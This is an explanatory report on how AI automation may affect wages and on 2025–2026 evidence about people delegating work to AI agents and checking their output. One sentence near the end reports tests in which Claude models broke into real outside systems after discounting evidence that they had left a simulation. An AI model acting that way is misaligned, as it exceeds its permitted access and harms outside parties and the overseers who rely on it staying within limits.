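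Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue while its quantity stays fixed and its price stays within limits. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples. Both lists are illustrative, and the boundary between the two kinds of work will depend on what people want in future.

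Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people made every delivery and machines did everything else. As compute grew, the supply of everything else would grow too, but the number of people would limit deliveries. An extra delivery would become more valuable until it was worth more than the compute needed to make it, and firms would then move compute to deliveries. People could still make deliveries alongside the machines.

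Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, although that theory might seem to suggest that people and machines should each keep to their own specialities. David Ricardo's original theory of trade doesn't require both sides to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which the small country trades. Restrepo likens an economy with abundant compute to the large country.

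Wages then depend on the cost of compute. A worker is worth the compute that would replace them in whichever of their tasks needs the most. For the claims handler this is a quarter of a machine-hour for every hour of phone calls. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is all the compute in the economy, H is the compute that would replace all the workers, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. People and compute simply add together, so having more compute no longer makes a worker more valuable.

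If an economy has 100 workers, each replaceable by one unit of compute, and 100 units of compute, the workers contribute half of the output and receive half of the income. When compute grows to 9,900 units, the workers contribute 100 units out of 10,000, so their share of income falls to 1% and the rest goes to the owners of compute. Output is fifty times larger, but each worker earns the same as before.

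The labour share can also fall while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. The paper estimates that more automation would reduce the share further and raise average wages, though pay might drop in some sectors.

Better algorithms don't necessarily reduce pay in Restrepo's model. If every kind of work came to need half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. Claims handlers' pay falls if the compute needed to do their work falls relative to the compute needed for other work.

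People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them. Restrepo attributes this to the large number of people available for such work, which keeps their pay too low for automation to be worthwhile. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace people in all such work, because sports fans, for example, want to watch human athletes.

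Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, the labour share could stay above half until the world's computers matched the computing power of eight billion human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, which makes the computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. By these figures, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. The labour share could collapse sooner than this suggests, because the estimate of the world's compute dates from 2023 and AI may be able to replace a worker with far less computation than a brain performs.

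In Restrepo's model, if AI also does scientific research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2, for example, and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30%. Growth stays finite because compute growth is set outside the model. In Korinek and Suh's model, automated research can make output infinite in a finite time, because higher output pays for more capital, which speeds up research again. They expect physical resources to interrupt this loop eventually, but until then the new technology would also raise wages, even after a wage collapse.

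### Gradual and sudden transitions

Wages could adjust smoothly if compute is scarcer than algorithms, or in jumps if algorithms are scarcer. When firms know how to automate a task but lack the compute, they wait until automating it is worthwhile, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. An insurer, for example, would automate file-checking first, and its claims handlers' pay would drift down as they moved from checking files to making calls. Growth elsewhere in the economy would then make the calls more valuable, and pay would recover. The insurer would start using machines for some calls only when handlers cost as much as the compute, so pay would not drop suddenly. Total wages rise throughout this transition.

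If compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. People whose work firms cannot yet automate may earn far more than their eventual replacement cost, because firms need the work and cannot get it any other way. Once machines can do the last of their tasks, this premium disappears at once, and total wages can also fall suddenly. A worker might earn four times the replacement cost one month and exactly the replacement cost the next.

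Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because tasks differ greatly in how much compute they need and how fast algorithms for them improve. They also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% between 1994 and 2003 to 4% between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, although algorithms also have theoretical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

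High costs could delay automation long after it becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. The study estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If many tasks are like this, the decades before full automation may matter more to today's workers than the eventual outcome.

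*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model by assuming that machines can never do certain physical bottleneck tasks because of limits on energy or reaction time. Restrepo defines bottleneck work as work that either holds back growth or becomes ever more valuable, so people who could do these tasks would have a lasting source of high pay. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the wages of people who can verify AI's work can similarly rise as those people become scarcer.

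These exceptions matter less if few people can share in them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income when automation is nearly complete. In the model, labour income depends partly on how many tasks still require people, a number that is shrinking, and partly on how much AI increases people's productivity in those tasks. A few remaining human tasks could therefore support high total wages, but only if AI made people productive enough at them.

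### Why wages collapse in one model and hold up in the other

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's, though it seems to contradict it, because the two comparisons start from different economies. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, where people do everything. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and people are well paid because they are scarce.

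Full automation ends that scarcity. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages then collapse from today's level to exactly what workers would have earned with no automation at all. They fall no further, as Restrepo's result implies.

Restrepo's guarantee would hold even if workers lost everything they have gained from working alongside machines. Thompson and colleagues accept that workers might be better off under full automation than with none, but doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit them. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

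### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo proves the guarantee by imagining that some workers leave the AGI economy and produce as they did before AGI. Suppose workers earned £100 a day on average before AGI and earn £80 now. If 1,000 of them moved to a "no-AGI zone", the main economy would lose £80,000 of output a day and the zone would produce £100,000, so total output would rise by £20,000. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already use people and compute as productively as possible, so moving workers cannot raise output. The average wage therefore cannot be below £100.

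The zone needs the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, so the proof applies to the average wage but not to each person's wage. For example, a surgeon could earn less than before while a cleaner earned more. The proof also requires that a small economy can be as productive per person as a large one, which follows from constant returns to scale.

The most doubtful assumption is that the people in the zone need nothing scarce except one another. Suppose each of them needs a plot of land that used to be almost free but that a data centre would now rent for £50 a day. Moving 1,000 people to the zone then costs £80,000 a day in lost work and £50,000 in lost rent, which is more than the £100,000 they produce there. The move no longer raises output, so the proof no longer rules out a wage of £80. If the rent rises to £100 a day, the proof no longer rules out any wage, however low.

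Restrepo acknowledges this problem but thinks it is limited, partly because AGI would help increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, the proof would still show that wages and rents combined rise, though this would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

Workers can also lose access to equipment. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy where capital can either equip workers or go into fully automated production. As robots improve, automated production becomes more profitable, and investors move capital into it until equipping people is equally profitable. People then have less equipment and produce less, so their wages can fall even though land is not scarce and returns to scale are constant. Wages rise only if the technology that helps people improves fast enough. If equipment receives a third of the income in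 the sector that employs people, that technology must improve more than half as fast as the robots.

Land and energy seem unlikely to hold wages down soon. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, that this share is not noticeably rising, and that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But a small share can still matter over time. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource that received 10% of income to their model, wages peaked after about ten years even in the scenario where automation never finishes.

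### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett argues that AGI could push wages below what a person needs to survive. In the short run, developers might produce artificial workers much faster than anyone could build the factories, roads and railways that make workers productive. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. In the kind of model Barnett uses, if workers receive two thirds of income, increasing the workforce a thousandfold without adding capital cuts wages by 90%.

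Barnett accepts that this calculation is too simple, because AGI would also help to build factories and invent better technology, which might raise wages for many years. But innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, each additional artificial worker still needs land and energy, and wages start to fall.

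Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept wages near subsistence in much the same way. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. Artificial workers would remove this lower limit, because they need only energy and hardware, which could cost less than a person needs to live on. They would also compete for land. If data centre operators could outbid farmers for farmland, food would become more expensive as wages fell.

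The long-run argument that scarce land will lower wages is hard to dismiss in principle, but the effect would be slow. If natural resources receive 5% of income and technology stands still, each doubling of both workers and capital in Barnett's model lowers wages by only about 3.4%. Halving wages would therefore take 20 doublings, a millionfold expansion. At the 18% growth of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, that would take about 80 years, and half of a typical wage in a rich country is still well above subsistence. Wages would fall faster if capital could not easily substitute for land, because landowners would then receive a growing share of income.

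Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The 20-year figure relies mainly on artificial workers multiplying much faster than the equipment they need, but investors would have a strong incentive to build that equipment. Land alone gives the figure little support. Trammell considers constant returns to scale a reasonable approximation while the economy is not too different from today's, but worries that capital could move away from uses that help people.

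These forecasts concern wages rather than living standards. Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards, because people could live on investments, government support or charity. Trammell expects that most people's income will eventually come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high. Governments now hesitate to tax productive people heavily because they might work less, but a tax would not make robots work less.

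## 2025 to 2026: people hand whole tasks to AI agents

By 2026, office workers were deciding many times a day whether to work through a task with a chatbot or hand all of it to an agent, much as firms in the economic models choose a method for each task. The best records of these choices are the usage logs of Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can't inspect the logs. All three companies sell agents, so they gain from reports of large savings and fast growth. To protect users' privacy, the companies mostly had AI models read and classify the conversations, which adds errors.

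### When delegation saves time

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* compares the cost of working through a task with a chatbot and the cost of delegating it to an agent. Each method has a fixed cost f for every task and a further cost m for every step. A task with s steps then costs

C = f + m × s

An agent has a higher f, because it takes longer to brief and its work takes longer to review. It has a lower m, because it does the steps itself. The two methods cost the same when the number of steps is

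s* = (f_agent − f_chat) / (m_chat − m_agent)

A chatbot takes less time than an agent for tasks with fewer than s* steps, and more time for longer tasks. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to brief and review, plus half a minute per step, while a chatbot takes 2 minutes for the opening question, plus 5 minutes per step. With these invented figures, s* is 18 / 4.5, or 4 steps.

| Steps in the task | Minutes with a chatbot | Minutes with an agent |
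|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 | 52 | 25 |
| 40 | 202 | 40 |

A claims handler who wants to know whether a policy covers hail should just ask the chatbot, but it makes sense to have an agent match 40 invoices from a garage against 40 repairs.

In this example, the threshold would fall only from 4 steps to 3.6 even if the agent's steps took no time. Halving the time for briefing and review would bring it down to 1.8. People would therefore delegate many more small tasks if the results were easier to check.

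The formula holds only if the agent succeeds. If it fails half the time, and the person then has to do the task with the chatbot, the threshold in the example rises from 4 steps to 9.5. The formula also uses a fixed review time, although longer work usually takes longer to check. If checking a step takes as long as doing it with the chatbot, the agent never saves time, however long the task is.

The model also predicts that people will take on bigger tasks. In the paper's example, a person has a budget of 87 units and four possible tasks. With only a chatbot, they can complete two short tasks, worth 120 together, but the longest task, with ten steps, would use 171 units. If they can also use an agent, all four tasks fit the budget and are worth 340 together.

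### Perplexity's matched sessions

Perplexity sells a search product that answers questions and, since February 2026, an agent called Computer. To compare them, the researchers found 10,000 cases in which the same user typed nearly the same opening request into both. This matching removes most differences between users and between tasks, but it leaves out requests that people would only give to an agent. Some users may also have turned to Computer because the search product had just failed to give them what they needed.

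Computer worked for 26 minutes per session on average, and Search for 33 seconds. The paper estimates that a person would need 269 minutes to finish the average task with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, which is 87% less time.

The researchers estimated the 269 minutes without timing anyone. They counted the actions Computer took and assumed how long a professional would need to do each by hand: 5 minutes for a typed command, 10 to edit a file, 15 to write one, and half a minute for a click in a web application. The 36 minutes are Computer's 26 minutes of running time plus an assumed 10 minutes for a person to write the request and review the result. A person might well take a more direct route than the agent, in which case the 269 minutes include work they would never have done.

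The researchers checked the estimate in two other ways. A language model given only the requests estimated an average of 227 minutes. The researchers also interviewed 25 users about their time savings, and those who could give figures typically reported working about 25 times as fast. Computer would still have saved time even if the assumed times for manual work were nearly seven times too high, so it probably saved time whenever its work was usable. It is harder to establish whether the work was usable. Users expressed clear dissatisfaction in their next message after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's, but these rates don't include errors that users missed.

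These data give only weak support to the formula. Users typed 46% more text in a typical Computer session, which fits the assumption that agents take longer to brief, but nobody measured how long users spent on review. The estimated saving also grows by about 2.4 minutes with each action the agent takes, but this is almost inevitable because the method adds assumed human time for most actions.

There is better evidence that agents change what people attempt. Requests to Computer fell outside the user's main occupation 59% of the time, compared with 50% for Search. About 23% of them involved a task from the O*NET database that never appeared in the same users' searches, such as developing a website or writing a training manual. But the shift toward supervising was smaller than the paper suggests. Requests to revise or verify something made up 24.6% of follow-up messages to Computer and 23.6%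 of those to Search.

### OpenAI's three groups of users

Codex is OpenAI's agent, originally for software development and now for office work too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how much people used Codex and ChatGPT. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors. They studied people with personal accounts, people whose employers had bought accounts, and OpenAI's own staff, and measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The figures below are for the weeks before 11 June 2026.

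| | Personal accounts | Employers' accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Share of output that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions for a task | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Delegation looks far more common in the second row than in the first because a few heavy users produce most of the output. Among engineers with employers' accounts, Codex produced 88% of all output but only 27% of the average engineer's output. A manager who reads that agents now produce most of the AI output at other companies could easily overestimate how many employees use them.

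Requests also became larger. In December 2025, 2.1% of the Codex users with personal accounts made at least one request for work that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who made a request for at least an hour of human work doubled over the same period, from 35% to 70%. An AI model estimated these durations from the wording of the requests, and the figures don't show whether Codex completed the work. Some of the increase could also come from people using Codex more often, since someone who makes more requests is more likely to make a large one.

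People usually handed over the largest piece of work at the start and then asked for smaller changes. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a task that would take a person over an hour.

At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile they ran for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock. Most users outside OpenAI still ran one agent at a time.

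OpenAI's staff are poor evidence of what other people do now, because they know the models well, face no usage limits, and swap methods with the people who build the product. Their managers also wanted them to switch. In January 2026 the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%, during a campaign that included training sessions. Johnston and colleagues see this as a preview of other workplaces once obstacles to adoption are gone. They also point out that if only model quality mattered, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways. The differences between the three groups suggest that training, access to files and a manager's encouragement matter a lot, although the groups also do different kinds of work.

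Tokens are a poor measure of finished work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output of tokens grew more than 50-fold, and the median lawyer's 13-fold, but the amount of work they finished did not necessarily grow as much. An agent generates tokens when it plans, writes commands and repeats failed steps, so an agent that settles a claim on the sixth attempt produces more tokens than one that settles it on the first. Moving a task from a chatbot to an agent can also raise the count.

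### Automation and augmentation in Anthropic's data

Since early 2025, Anthropic has tracked how people divide work with its model, Claude, in a series of reports, the Economic Index. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user contributes little beyond the request. The user may simply give an instruction, such as "translate this document", or may only send back corrections, such as asking for a more casual version of an email. Conversations in which the user learns something or develops the work with Claude count as augmentation.

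The classification covers only what happens in the conversation. If a claims handler has Claude translate a witness statement and then spends an hour comparing the translation with the file, the conversation still counts as automation. Each conversation also counts once, whether it produces a sentence or a website.

On Claude.ai, the chat service, the split between automation and augmentation has changed less than one might expect. In the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, HR Dive reports, 43% of use was automation and 57% augmentation. By September 2025 automation had reached about half. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found augmentation slightly ahead again in conversations from November 2025. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) took this to mean that AI was mostly helping people do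 their jobs, but such a narrow lead is weak evidence for that.

Businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude use it very differently. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of this use as automation. That is unsurprising, because when a program sends Claude a thousand invoices overnight, nobody is there to work with it.

Delegation can therefore grow elsewhere even if its share on Claude.ai stays steady. By February 2026, according to The Decoder, coding was moving from the chat service to the direct connection, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a growing part of the traffic. If the people who delegate most leave the chat service, the remaining users will look more collaborative even if nobody's habits have changed.

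The June 2026 edition, the latest, measures delegation more directly. A classifier rated how far Claude made its own decisions in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat service and its office agent, Cowork, combined. About a third of the gap arose because people produce different things with Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more when producing the same kind of thing. People writing a blog post typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude in chat or Cowork, but typically sent only one message in a Claude Code session.

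Claude Code users also choose the strongest models more often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the mid-range model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. This supports the view of Morris and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues that capability alone doesn't determine autonomy, since people gave similar models different amounts of freedom in different products. But people who want to delegate may pick the product that makes it easy.

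Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their conversations. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and their chances of finding another job. They also expected AI to be capable of more of their work within a year. This may be because people who are already enthusiastic about AI delegate more to it. METR's first trial with software developers also showed that people can badly misjudge what AI does for them.

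### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions while an agent works, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. The paper distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

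On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A typical session had four rounds, and Claude took about ten actions after each instruction. This division resembles Licklider's partnership, although Claude was already making nearly a third of the planning decisions.

The 70% figure probably overstates how much people decide when they use coding agents. The study left out the substantial amount of work that Claude Code does without anyone in the conversation. It also counted all decisions equally, so choosing to rebuild an insurer's payment system counted the same as choosing to fix its logo.

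People who understood the subject got more out of the agent. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the transcript contained hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or better. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little.

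Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which may not include programming. An accountant who has never written code counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules the accounts must follow and notice when the program breaks one. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On this evidence, an insurer might do better to teach its claims handlers to use a coding agent than to hire programmers and teach them insurance.

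The link between expertise and success could partly come from how the study measured them. The classifier judged both from the same conversation, and one sign of expertise was correcting Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after the session, so some of the code it counted as successful may have gone unused.

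### Why faster work brings less extra output

AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the gain was 50% for projects and only 30% for releases, the versions of software that developers make available to users. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* attributes these figures to a study by Demirer and colleagues of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Agents that work alone raised coding activity the most, followed by agents that work alongside the developer (140%) and tools that complete a line of code (40%).

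Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of why. Suppose writing code takes a little over a third of the work needed for a release, and people do everything else, such as agreeing what to build and reviewing the result, at the same speed as before. If writing code then becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases come only 1.3 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, releases would come less than 1.6 times as fast. Developers may also be writing code they never meant to release, or putting more into each release.

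Mistakes can limit output, as slow work can. Economists use the term "O-ring" for production in which one bad step spoils everything, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb applied this idea to AI and showed that the people left in a process limit the return on automating the rest of it. Suppose an insurance claim has five steps and a handler gets each one right 95% of the time. All five steps go right for 77% of claims. If AI takes over four steps and gets each right 99% of the time, the figure rises to 91%. Perfecting the AI could raise it only to 95%, because the handler would still make mistakes in the fifth step. The insurer could gain more by giving the handler extra time for that step.

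By the same arithmetic, a fast agent can be worthless. If it gets each of the four steps right only 85% of the time, about half of claims contain an error. The insurer then either pays people to find the errors or settles many claims wrongly.

The order of the steps also matters. Johnston and colleagues cite a paper by Demirer and colleagues, which finds that AI raises productivity most when it can do several neighbouring steps in a row. Each time a person hands work to an AI system, somebody has to explain what to do and check the result. In an invented example, a task has five steps that each take a person 5 minutes, and every handover to AI takes 4 minutes of the person's time.

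| Steps AI does | Handovers | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 minutes |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 3 | 22 minutes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 14 minutes |

AI does three steps in both of the last two rows, but it saves 3 minutes in one and 11 in the other. Giving AI a step that a person does better can also make sense. If AI is good at steps 1 and 3 but mediocre at step 2, letting it do all three saves 9 minutes compared with having a person do step 2. This is worthwhile unless the extra mistakes in step 2 take more than 9 minutes to fix. Surveys that count how many of a job's tasks AI can do leave out this effect because they don't account for which tasks come next to each other.

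### Human attention as the bottleneck

At Anthropic, agents do a lot of work while people still direct them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Demand for Claude probably explains some of the increase in sales.

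*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Employees also spent more time organising agents, for instance by writing instructions for groups of them or building tools to monitor them. Such work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

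People could not have read everything the agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates that one person would need 12 hours to read a week of their agents' output in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance, and 424 hours in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours. Much of that text is intermediate work that nobody needs to see, so the estimates show that people must choose what to read, but not how much they should read.

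Hochstein also notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer costs the company very little, unlike an idle employee, who still draws a salary. The waiting matters only if it delays something valuable, and an engineer with ten agents may be right to leave nine waiting while thinking about the tenth.

Companies can relieve the bottleneck by changing who does what. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. All of them were Anthropic's customers, and firms that had tried Claude and given it up might have described something else.

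Few employers can yet remove the person from a job entirely. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory found no occupation in the O*NET database in which Claude handles every task. An insurer could still change the claims handler's job by having an agent read the file, check the estimate and draft the decision in one run. The handler would then spend the day on the phone and on the claims the agent couldn't settle.

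## 2025 to 2026: who checks the work of AI agents

An insurer whose AI agents draft decisions faster than people can read them has to choose which drafts to check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that checking will limit companies' gains from AI more than AI's abilities will. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data accumulate, but the cost of checking the result stays high because checking depends on people's time and experience.

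### What checking costs

The model gives the cost of checking a task as

c = w × t / S

where w is the checker's pay, t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns in milliseconds whether code will compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was worth backing. Catalini, Hui and Wu count this wait as a cost because whoever approved the work remains responsible for any mistake until it comes to light. An experienced checker can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait.

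Hiring better checkers can make checking more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed. An expert who works four times as fast as a novice lowers the cost only if the expert earns less than four times as much per hour.

A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a person, and checks the result when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether each condition holds.

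| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone, such as copying the total from a repair bill | Runaway risk zone, such as writing a huge program in which any line might hide a security flaw |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone, such as mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as deciding whether an insurer should expand abroad |

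As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If checkers become less experienced, tasks also move from left to right. Both changes enlarge the runaway risk zone, where firms can afford to produce work but not to check it.

The size of that zone can't be calculated from the model, because Catalini, Hui and Wu assume the shape of the cost curves and don't estimate them from data. The formula may also exaggerate the cost of long waits. For example, insuring a bridge against design faults for 30 years costs far less than 30 years of an engineer's salary.

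### Checking 100 reports a day

Suppose an agent writes 100 claims reports a day and makes a mistake in 5 of them. A person can check 10 reports a day, corrects every mistake in them, and costs £200 a day. A correct report is worth £30 to the insurer and a wrong one nothing. The best approach depends on how much harm each wrong report does.

| Approach | Reports used | Mistakes left | Daily gain if a mistake does £100 of harm | Daily gain if a mistake does £1,000 of harm |
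|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 100 | 5 | £2,350 | −£2,150 |
| One person checks 10 at random, and the insurer uses all 100 | 100 | 4.5 | £2,215 | −£1,835 |
| One person checks 10, and the insurer uses only those | 10 | 0 | £100 | £100 |
| Ten people check everything | 100 | 0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| One person checks the 10 most doubtful, which contain 4 of the 5 mistakes | 100 | 1 | £2,670 | £1,770 |

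Random checks remove very few mistakes, because a person who reads a tenth of the reports finds only a tenth of the errors. They are better for noticing when the agent gets worse. If it started making mistakes in 20% of reports, ten random checks a day would find at least one faulty report on about 89% of days. They protect poorly against a rare disaster, because the sample would miss the disastrous report nine times out of ten.

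The insurer does best if it knows which reports to doubt. One checker directed to those reports then achieves more than ten people who read everything, even when mistakes do £1,000 of harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want companies to invest in tools that show experts what an agent has done and where it may have gone wrong. They expect companies to rely on sampling and automated tests in any case, because the number of experts can't grow as fast as agents' output.

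### Why unchecked work can be profitable

A firm may skip checks that would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Suppose each mistake at an insurer does £1,000 of harm, but the insurer bears only £100 of it because few customers appeal wrongly refused claims. If the insurer can't tell which reports are doubtful, it makes the most money by checking none of them. It then gains £2,350 a day, but it and its customers together lose £2,150. Ten checkers would turn that joint loss into a gain of £1,000 but cut the insurer's profit by more than half.

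Competition makes this worse if customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, because the careful firm then has higher costs and can't charge more. Other firms also get part of the benefit of checking, since they learn from the mistakes it uncovers and can use the tools it produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore favour liability rules and compulsory insurance that make firms pay for the harm their agents do. They expect AI companies to start selling guaranteed results and to compete on how well they can absorb the cost of failures.

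The argument is weaker for mistakes that are discovered quickly. A firm whose agent sends customers the wrong invoices will soon lose business, with or without a law. Firms have the most to gain from skipping checks when the harm appears years later or falls on people who can't trace it to the firm.

### How people supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take all actions without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

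Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic infers that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. In Feng's terms, they move from approver to something close to observer, except that they can redirect the agent as well as shut it off.

The change may be smaller than it looks. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen users and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Interruptions also aren't always a sign of careful oversight. People interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17% of cases, and to supply missing information or corrections in 32%. The logs also can't show how many mistakes people missed while watching the agent, and Bainbridge described this weakness in operators who monitor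 automatic plants.

The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The growth was steady even when Anthropic released new models, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed to it, along with better AI.

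Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. This fits the prediction that people check less as checking becomes harder, although complex tasks may also attract more experienced users. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

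Agents can reduce the burden of checking by asking for help. Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. An agent that could tell exactly when it was likely to be wrong would give its user something like the last row of the table above. But Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask at the wrong moments, and an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after discounting evidence that they were no longer in a simulation.

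### Where future checkers will come from

A senior claims handler can spot a suspicious repair estimate partly because of the thousands of ordinary ones they read as a junior. If agents read the ordinary estimates, new staff may never learn to recognise the suspicious ones. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with practice and fades over time, and eventually settles at

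S = (routine work + simulated practice) / rate of fading

Suppose a trainee does 1,000 hours of routine work a year and a tenth of all experience fades each year, so experience settles at the equivalent of 10,000 hours. If agents take over 80% of the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually settles at 2,000 hours, and checking costs five times as much at the same pay. After ten years, experience would still be about 4,900 hours, so a company could save money on juniors for a long time before it noticed a shortage of experts.

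An employer also has little reason to prevent the shortage on its own. If an insurer pays to train a junior, that junior can leave for another insurer, so each insurer would rather hire experts than train them.

A working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit in Anthropic's study of coding agents, so the model's assumption that people have to do a kind of work to learn to check it is only partly true. Experience mattered more when something went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found hard evidence of eventual success in 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

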